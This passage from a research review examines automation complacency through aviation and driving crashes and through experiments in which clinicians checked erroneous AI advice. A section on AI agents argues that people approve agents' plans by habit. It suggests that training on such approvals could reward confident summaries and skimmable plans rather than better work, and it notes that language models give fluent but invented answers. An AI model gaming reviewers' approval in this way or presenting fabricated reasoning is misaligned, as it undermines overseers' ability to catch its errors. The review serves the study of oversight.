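Sidney Dekker, who has objected to complacency as an explanation, reconstructed the approach for the Board in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009). The left of the 737's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, was giving false readings. About ten minutes before the crash, at 8,000 feet, a horn sounded that normally warns pilots they are landing without their wheels down. The captain said "Radio Altimeter", so the crew evidently knew about the fault.

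The pilots were using the right-hand autopilot and flight computer, which get their height readings from the right altimeter. Pilots' manuals and training suggested that this would protect the automation from a fault in the left altimeter, but did not mention that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, always uses the left one.

Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal descent path, so the crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. As they left 2,000 feet, the autothrottle was receiving a height of about −8 feet. It switched to a mode meant for the last moments of a landing and cut the engines to idle. The display read "RETARD", which is also the label for a mode used in ordinary descents. The crew needed idle power at that point, so for 70 seconds the aircraft behaved as they expected.

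The speed then fell below the chosen landing speed, but the autothrottle kept the engines at idle instead of adding power as it should have, while the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path. The crew spent those 30 seconds completing the landing checklist. They intervened too late, when the control column shook to warn of a stall.

The airspeed was on the pilots' displays throughout. Dekker distinguishes between data that were available, meaning physically present, and data that were observable given the display and everything else the crew had to do. To catch this error, the pilots had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down.

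The Board put more weight on what the crew failed to do. Its final report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, Amsterdam Schiphol Airport*, attributes the stall to a failure to monitor airspeed and pitch, and criticises the attempted recovery. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of that report adds that the crew neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the approach. FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* notes that the approach was not stabilised at 1,000 feet, although the Board accepted that the descent had "obscured" the mode change. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the crew had rushed.

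These accounts largely agree on the events. The crew did not monitor the speed well enough, and Dekker offers a reason why that could happen to competent pilots. Dekker's weakest claim is that the crew thought they had isolated the fault. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, which is reason enough to use the right-hand autopilot. About three minutes before the crash, one of the pilots also tried to engage the left autopilot, which is odd if they were deliberately avoiding the left side. The manuals are weaker evidence than a record of what these pilots believed, because they show only what a 737 pilot could reasonably have believed. Dekker concedes that the data can never fully settle why people acted as they did.

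The crew had noticed the faulty altimeter but, if Dekker is right, did not understand which systems depended on it. That would make the problem a gap at the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness rather than too much trust in general. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues from aviation cases that displays should show what the automation is trying to achieve and whether its data are valid. Either would have helped here. After the accident, the manufacturer's advice amounted to telling crews to mistrust the automation and monitor it more closely, which Dekker thought would do little.

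### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. The table draws on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

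| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
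| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Steers left |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and the car gave no alert during that second. The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

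The operator had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 44 mph in about 70 feet. An attentive operator would therefore have had just over four seconds to start braking. When the operator looked up, the car was about 60 feet from the pedestrian, too close to stop even if she had reacted instantly.

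Investigators also tested visibility at the site at the same time of night. A police officer driving the car towards a colleague with a bicycle could see her from 637 feet away. That probably overstates how far an ordinary driver could see, because the officer knew where to look and was driving at 5 mph. But an attentive driver could have stopped within even half that distance.

Evidence about the operator's attention is unusually good. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had put the phone away and was attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her around that time.

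The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". A camera had recorded her monitoring before anything went wrong, so the label does not rest on circular reasoning from the crash itself. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a time. A system still in development and the danger to pedestrians warranted more checking than this, so her monitoring would have been complacent even if nobody had been hurt.

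Trust in the automation is a less certain explanation. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and may have come to believe that the car could manage without her. She may also have been bored, or have thought that nobody would check the video, which Uber rarely reviewed. The investigators had no rating of her trust in the automation and no recording of her manual driving.

The NTSB had some indirect evidence about workload. Uber had previously put two people in each car, and the NTSB concluded that removing the second increased the demands on the remaining operator. This operator nevertheless had time to watch television, so underload seems more likely than overload.

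Nineteen minutes before the crash, when the show was already streaming, the car warned the operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control within about three seconds. She would therefore have passed an evaluation that tested only takeovers with a warning, even though she could not deal with the later automation error, which gave almost no warning.

### A hands-free crash in San Antonio

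Uber's operator was working in a test vehicle, whereas the driver in a crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 was using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that Ford sells to the public. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda standing in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

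The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) includes data from a camera that tracked one driver's gaze. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Otherwise he was looking at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact.

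During those last five seconds, however, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for just under five seconds and then glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds would never get an alert, despite watching the road only about 4 percent of the time.

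An attentive driver could probably have avoided the Honda, though perhaps only narrowly. The road was lit, and a stretched bulb filament showed that the Honda's brake or parking light was on. A driver ahead of the Ford, who was controlling her speed manually, changed lanes in time. She described it as a narrow escape and did not remember seeing any lights on the Honda.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted and attributed this to "overreliance" on the automation. The gaze data support the finding of distraction well. Its cause is harder to establish, because people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, and nobody knows how often this driver did so. The two alerts do suggest that he repeatedly neglected the road.

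He may also have had a reason to expect the car to stop. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because of concern about false alarms, but it could respond to them at lower speeds. The owner's manual did not mention the difference, so a driver who had seen the car stop for a queue at 40 mph could easily have expected the same at 75. As with Turkish Airlines 1951, the operator lacked a fact about the automation that he was unlikely to learn safely from experience.

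About two weeks later, the driver told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road and did not recall any alerts. Without the gaze data, an investigator might have concluded that he had looked ahead and failed to see a dark car, just as some of the test-track drivers seem to have looked ahead and missed a garbage bag.

The same NTSB investigation covered a BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia eight days later, which killed two people. That driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB again cited overreliance, but the crash provides little evidence about trust because there were so many other causes.

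### Collections of incidents and accidents

Jones and Endsley (1996), as recounted in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), analyzed 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from US pilots and controllers. They sorted the errors by level of situation awareness. The largest category was failure to monitor available information, an error at the first level, perception. The most common reason was distraction by another task. Overreliance on automation, which they counted separately, was less common.

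Gawron also reprints Endsley's classification of 14 aviation accidents investigated around 1990 in which situation awareness was a factor. Twelve included a failure to perceive something, seven a failure to understand it, and two a failure to project what would happen next; many involved more than one of these errors. Only two entries mention an automation failure, so the list is mostly about flying in general.

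Both collections fit the theory that errors go unnoticed because attention is on other tasks. But perception errors may also be the easiest kind to find afterwards. A recorder shows that the speed was falling and the crew did nothing, but what they believed about an altimeter is much harder to discover. An analyst could defensibly code Turkish Airlines 1951 as either a failure to perceive the speed or a failure to understand the fault. Voluntary reports are also limited because pilots cannot report errors they never noticed.

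Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that the US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned private and other non-airline pilots in November 2026 about relying too heavily on autopilots. The warning concerned controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. About 40 such accidents happen in a typical year, and about half are fatal, but these figures reveal little about automation because nobody counted how many of the accidents involved it.

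The committee noted that an autopilot can hold height and heading while ice builds up, fuel becomes unbalanced or a sensor fails, which is Bainbridge's point about controllers that hide a growing fault. Some autopilots also cannot compare the aircraft's position with the terrain. The committee named automation as a contributing factor but did not say how many accidents it contributed to. The best-documented danger in its study of 41 accidents was pilots flying by sight who continued into cloud or poor visibility. This happened in 11 accidents, all of them fatal. The committee also credited better awareness technology with reducing these accidents overall, so its warning about automation is not evidence that cockpit automation does more harm than good.

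### Signallers on an ordinary afternoon

Workplace studies can record what operators do when nothing goes badly wrong. *Understanding Is Key*, the survey of rail signallers who trusted their route-setting program in normal running but not in disruption, also included observations. A researcher watched 21 signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time and noted every five seconds what each was doing.

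On average, the signallers spent 48 percent of the time monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent on activities unrelated to signalling. None left the workstation for three minutes or more. People doing the same job at the same time of day differed a good deal, so the researchers compared the questionnaires of those who intervened most and least.

Trust in the program was higher among signallers who intervened less. These signallers were also more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, but no more likely to rate it as competent. The researchers concluded that, in real workplaces, understanding automation may matter more to trust and use than its reliability, which laboratory experiments emphasise.

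The link with understanding is plausible, but the ranking is not well supported. The study compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. With 19 statements and three activities, the researchers made 57 comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which. A statement about reliability separated the two groups almost as well as the statements about understanding (t = 2.43, compared with 2.85 and 2.78). The signallers all agreed that the program performed well in normal running, so those answers could not explain why some intervened more than others.

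It is also unclear whether intervening less was beneficial. The researchers did not record whether the program was about to make a poor decision, so a signaller who rarely intervened may have understood it well or may have let its mistakes pass. Signallers who spent more time on other things also found the program easier to understand and had more faith in decisions they were unsure about. Better understanding could therefore help operators direct their attention, or it could make them confident enough to pay less attention to the program.

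### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Accident files have the opposite gap. They describe errors that operators missed but rarely count the ones they caught, and they contain little about ordinary operation. Suppose that investigators find poor monitoring in a share a of accidents, and that operators monitor equally poorly in a share b of all operating time. Poor monitoring then goes with an accident rate

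[a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

times as high as good monitoring. If a is 70 percent and b is also 70 percent, the answer is 1, and poor monitoring makes no difference. If b is 20 percent, the answer is about 9. The accident files would look the same in both cases, because they supply only a.

Tempe is a partial exception, since the camera footage gives b for that one trip. The operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so the fact that she was looking down before the crash is weak evidence by itself that inattention contributed to it. The main evidence that it did is the sight lines and braking distances, which show that looking up earlier would probably have prevented the death.

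Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and presumably dealt with most of these encounters. Operators recorded their takeovers on the tablet, so the company could have estimated how often they caught the car's errors and how that rate varied with where they were looking.

Hindsight creates a separate problem, because investigators who know that the airspeed mattered notice it more readily than the radio calls, flap settings and checklist items that also needed attention. Even a definition can depend on knowing the outcome. According to Gawron, the Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An analyst who calls the assumption unjustified only because the system failed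 is just restating that it failed. The Turkish Airlines crew's assumption was wrong, but their manuals partly justified it.

### What investigators find that experimenters would not

Accidents can reveal errors that experimenters would not think to test. Probably nobody would have designed an experiment in which the crew know about a faulty sensor, take the precaution the manuals suggest, and then lose speed because one device is connected to the other side. Accidents also show what people do when nobody seems to be watching, such as streaming a television show, which a participant in a driving study would hardly do with an experimenter in the car.

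A single case can also disprove a general claim. Nearly 11,000 hours on an aircraft did not guarantee that a captain would catch an autothrottle error, nor did eye tracking and alerts guarantee that a driver would watch the road. Investigators can trace such failures to decisions made away from the controls, such as Boeing's choice of what to put in its manuals, Ford's alert timer setting and Uber's removal of the second operator. Laboratory experiments usually hold these decisions constant.

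Accident files don't show how drivers behave when no crash follows, but data collected from cars could eventually do so. Ford already collects gaze and alert data from a limited number of randomly selected cars while BlueCruise is operating, whether or not they crash. Researchers could use such data to estimate how often drivers barely look at the road for five seconds, and compare that with where drivers looked in the seconds before crashes. But they would also need a reliable list of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened. The San Antonio car's main automation module recorded nothing about the crash, and no US rule required it to.

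## Experiments with people who check AI advice

In experiments with AI advice, researchers know which advice was wrong, so they can count the errors that people catch, which they can't do from accident files. They can also have the same person judge a case with and without the advice. Most of the better experiments are in medicine. In these, the AI either marks suspicious places on a scan or is a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in writing. A doctor who accepts wrong advice without weighing the other evidence shows automation bias, but a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell what the doctor weighed.

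### Scans and diagnoses that the AI got wrong

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without. The software's errors were real, but the experimenters chose the scans so that half contained a false alarm. They also showed the radiologists five correct detections beforehand to build trust in the software.

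Rainey, Bond and colleagues (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 2025) gave 94 student and qualified radiographers three X-ray examinations each, chosen at random from a set of 21. The AI was wrong on 9 of the 21. The radiographers made a diagnosis, then saw a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the AI, and then the AI's diagnosis. They could revise their answer after seeing each one.

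*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, also reports an experiment in which the AI's mistakes were its own. The 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise theirs. Sánchez (2026) describes a fourth experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they examined a set of 60 mammograms, chosen to contain many AI errors, with and without AI prompts.

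The table covers only the cases that the AI got wrong. The percentages for the dermatology experiment follow from its published counts.

| Experiment | People | What was scored | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 inexperienced radiologists | Certain that there was no aneurysm | 63% | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 moderately experienced | Same | 60% | 47% |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 very experienced | Same | 63% | 63% |
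| Eye-tracking experiment | 10 breast-screening readers | Cancers found (median) | 71% | 39% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students | Correct diagnosis | 59% | 49% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 40 qualified radiographers | Correct diagnosis | 69% | 64% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Correct answer | 52% | 34% |

In all four experiments, at least some participants did worse with wrong AI advice than without AI. The evidence is weakest for the radiographers, because their accuracy changed significantly only when the AI was right, and 43 percent of them viewed the X-rays on a phone.

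Experience protected the aneurysm readers, but each group had only three people. Sánchez describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

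The breast-screening readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked, much as the air traffic participants missed conflicts that their aid had not highlighted. Many of the aneurysm readers worried little about the AI missing an aneurysm, because they assumed its makers had tuned it to miss almost nothing. The experiment tested only their response to false alarms, so it couldn't show whether that assumption was safe.

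Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the experimenters put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent in the other group.

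If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice. Because all participants had access to AI and had taken the course, the trial can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none, or whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

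Even doctors who judge a case correctly may act on the AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents classified breast images and recommended what to do next with AI risk estimates available, some of them wrong. In 19.4 percent of the cases that they classified correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. Legal risk may be one reason. Two of the aneurysm readers said it would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding that they personally doubted.

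Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases, so some of the harm from wrong AI advice may have little to do with its coming from a machine.

### Whether the advice helps on balance

The same AI that misled the dermatology physicians also raised their overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Let e be the share of questions that the AI gets wrong, G the gain in accuracy when it is right and H the loss when it is wrong. The overall change is

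(1 − e)G − eH.

The published counts give G = 16.1 percentage points, H = 18.5 and e = 12.5 percent, which yields the observed gain of 11.8 points. The gain would fall to zero at e = G ÷ (G + H), or about 47 percent. This assumes the physicians would treat an AI with that error rate as they treated this one, but they probably wouldn't once they noticed how often it was wrong.

The physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when the AI was wrong. The AI alone would have scored 87.5 percent on the same questions, better than the physicians did with its help. Sánchez reports a similar gap in a trial with 50 physicians, who scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Making doctors more suspicious of all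 AI advice could therefore lower their accuracy, though these counts don't measure how much harm each mistake would do.

AI advice that is occasionally wrong can still improve decisions made under time pressure. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma clinicians a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations than without AI, although the recommendations were occasionally wrong. A summary of the patient's information without a recommendation did not improve decisions significantly. All the clinicians worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show how they would have handled the errors with more time.

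Planted errors also make AI look more dangerous than it may be in use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which each pathologist worked both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve of these errors, or 0.2 percent of all observations, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

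The largest trial in Sánchez's review supports the same conclusion. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI support. If AI had made the people reading the scans careless, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was well within chance, so the trial is evidence against a large harm but doesn't prove a benefit.

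### What trust, workload and awareness predicted

None of these experiments showed that trust, workload or situation awareness predicted who would catch the AI's errors, and most were not designed to test this. The trial with AI-trained physicians scored diagnoses and reasoning, and the aneurysm experiment recorded ratings of the scans, recommendations and reading times. Rainey and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 5 but reported only group averages, which fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. The students trusted the AI more and lost more accuracy when it was wrong, but they also knew less, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of trust.

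When residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed how they classified a mammogram, they cited trusting the AI over their own judgement about as often as they cited a finding they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, trust was their main stated reason. They gave these explanations after the fact. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also warns that people's reliance can change while their stated confidence stays the same.

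The best predictor was the physicians' judgement of whether the sources that the AI cited for a particular answer supported it. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge each source regardless of what they thought of the answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
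| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was sensible, because the AI was right on 93 percent of questions when most raters thought a source supported its answer, compared with 66 percent otherwise. But sources that seemed to support a wrong answer misled the physicians. In Lee and See's terms, trust in an answer's sources has high specificity, and it predicted much more than ratings of trust in a whole system usually do. However, the physicians rated the sources after reading the AI's answer, so some who were already persuaded may have judged the sources more generously.

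An older experiment, reported in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), tried to raise situation awareness directly. Online participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Each participant saw charts of ten proposed landings, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some were also shown the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle beforehand, and some of this group had to answer questions about that information. The AI was always right for 90 participants, while for another 90 it was right 60 percent of the time and failed under a particular weather condition.

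Participants who had the extra information accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), but still accepted roughly 40 percent of them. They also reported more mental demand and effort. There was no time limit, so the extra effort did not take time from other tasks, as it would for a busy controller.

The benefit may have come more from the information than from awareness in general. The AI failed in certain weather, and only participants who saw the weather could learn when to doubt the AI. Srivastava and colleagues measured shared awareness by how often participants agreed with the AI, a measure they call crude, so they couldn't test whether more aware participants caught more errors. Participants' general trust in technology, measured beforehand, did not predict whether they accepted the AI's wrong recommendations.

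### Fluent answers that take long to check

Like the Turkish Airlines autothrottle error, AI errors often come with no alarm. A bigger difference from simpler automation is that a language model's wrong answer can look as well argued as a right one. A gauge monitor can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, whereas a model's wrong diagnosis may rest on an invented fact, a misread source or a faulty inference, with nothing to show which sentence is wrong. Explanations don't reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

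Checking also takes longer for some tasks than for others. A radiologist can look at a marked artery in seconds, and the aneurysm readers' average time per scan fell from 179 seconds to 136 with AI. Sánchez argues that checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, the AI drafts it in 2 minutes and a full check takes 50. A person who checks properly saves 8 minutes, and one who doesn't check saves 58. In the expected-value rule for checking, c, the effort of a check, is then nearly as large as the effort of doing the job, so checking is worthwhile only if errors are fairly common or the stakes are high.

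Programmers describe the same problem. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) analysed 978 online posts by developers, and a dominant theme was that AI code takes far less work to generate than to review. One reviewer complained of submissions of one to two thousand lines, and one team refused to review more than 500 lines at a time. Such posts overrepresent people with a grievance, and they don't show how many bugs reviewers miss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how reviewers judge AI-written code.

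Trust doesn't seem to be why developers use AI. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a 2025 poll in which 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46 percent distrusted the output and 33 percent trusted it. The railway signallers likewise kept using a route-setting program they felt neutral about.

Aviation is the closest parallel to control-room work. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared ways for AI to support pilots' decisions in a realistic task. Pilots given only a recommendation relied on it too heavily and thought less about matters beyond the system's limits than they did with a baseline version. They were also no faster than with continuous AI support. Continuous support worked less well when the change from normal flight to an abnormal situation was disruptive.

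### Whether overseeing AI erodes the ability to oversee it

AI agents do more than give advice. They carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or making payments, and ask a person to approve some of them. In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents this way weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, actions and reports faster than anyone can review them, so people start approving them by habit. They cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that people who hand over a task get less practice at the reasoning they need to judge it, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, and that beginners may never acquire that reasoning.

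Reviewers' mistakes can also feed back into the agents, because developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 10 are bad. An alert reviewer who rejects 8 of the bad plans and no good ones approves 92, while a tired reviewer who rejects only 2 bad plans approves 98. If the tired reviewer's approvals are compared with the alert reviewer's, the agent appears to have improved although its plans are the same. Training on such approvals could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

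The first step has the most support, since much of the research on monitoring shows that people pay less attention to automation that usually works. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no direct test of it. Their evidence for lost skill includes developers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither measures whether anyone became worse at catching an agent's errors.

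Better evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a live video of the bowel. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and others of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent after. A change in the patients or the season could also explain this drop.

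A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, some before they had AI, some while they used it and some after the experimenters took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

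| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times those before, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller loss could still have occurred.

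Both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when their unassisted work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which may mean that they never came to depend on it. An earlier trial had found that AI helps most with small growths, but the Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have shown a loss of skill at spotting them.

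These studies measure a skill that endoscopists need when the AI misses something, but they don't test the general claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. A test of that claim would follow two groups for months, one doing a job by hand and the other supervising an agent that does it, and give both groups the same planted errors to find at the start and the end.

Anticipating the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation. But people adapt by finding out when they were wrong, which depends on how soon an agent's mistakes become visible. A developer whose program crashes the same afternoon will learn when to doubt the agent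 much sooner than a doctor whose patient goes elsewhere.

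## Tests of adjustable automation

If people lose track of a task because a machine always does it, a designer could occasionally give the task back to them. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to change how much the machine does, as pilots do when they switch an autopilot on or off, while in adaptive automation the system triggers the change. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, describes three changes that a cockpit could make. It could take over all of a task, take over part of it, or leave the task with the pilot but change its demands, for example by accepting spoken commands instead of manual ones.

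Designers of adjustable automation have had two purposes, which can conflict. The first is to relieve busy operators by giving them more automation. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes adaptive automation as supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy. The second is to keep operators attentive and in practice by giving them less automation.

### Giving a task back to restore monitoring

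The best early evidence concerns readiness. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used much the same flight simulation as the gauge-monitoring experiments. Automation monitored the engines in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines manually for ten minutes before the task was automated again. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. For the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

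All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in their first 40 minutes of using it. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures, even though the automation was doing the task again.

This experiment measured failure detection directly, which most later ones did not. But it gives little support to the idea that a system has to sense the operator's state, because the first group's monitoring improved even though they got the task back on a fixed timetable, regardless of need. The manual period may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or just made them look at the gauges again.

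The performance-based version would also be hard to use outside a laboratory. The experimenters knew who was missing failures because they had planted the failures themselves. A system in real use normally can't count the errors its operator misses, because if it could recognise them, it would correct them.

### What can trigger a change

An adaptive system needs a trigger, and each of the usual candidates has blind spots. The examples below are invented.

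| Trigger | Example | What it can miss | What can set it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task events | More than 12 aircraft in the sector | A tired controller in light traffic | Heavy but orderly traffic |
| Falling performance | Slower replies to pilots | Someone who keeps up by working much harder | A deliberate pause to deal with something urgent |
| Physiology | Faster heartbeat or wider pupils | Overload that barely changes the signal | Movement, worry or a darker screen |
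| Self-report | A workload rating of 8 out of 10 | Someone too busy to answer | A different idea of what "8" means |
| A model's forecast | Predicted load in the next few seconds | Problems that the model leaves out | Work that this operator finds easy |

Making a task more demanding may not worsen performance. In an experiment Morrison describes, people whose tracking task became more demanding tracked about as well as before and did better at a second task, apparently because they had changed how they tracked.

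Several studies have examined performance triggers. Calhoun, Ward and Ruff studied them for supervisory control in 2011, and a follow-up in 2012 tested a tailored version. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *On the effectiveness of performance-based adaptive automation*, compared trigger designs using data from three experiments, in which 10, 38 and 40 people ran a simulated process plant. The designs differed in which task the trigger was based on, what counted as normal performance and how large a deviation activated the trigger.

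None of the designs was convincingly effective. They were generally better at avoiding misses than false alarms. Performance on the main task was usually a better guide than performance on a secondary task. This surprised Sauer and colleagues. People tend to protect the main task, so one would expect performance on the secondary task to suffer first.

False alarms matter because overload is usually less common than normal work. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 10 of every 100 short periods. A trigger that detects 8 of those 10 but also fires in 15 percent of the other 90 will fire 21 or 22 times, and 13 or 14 of those will be false alarms.

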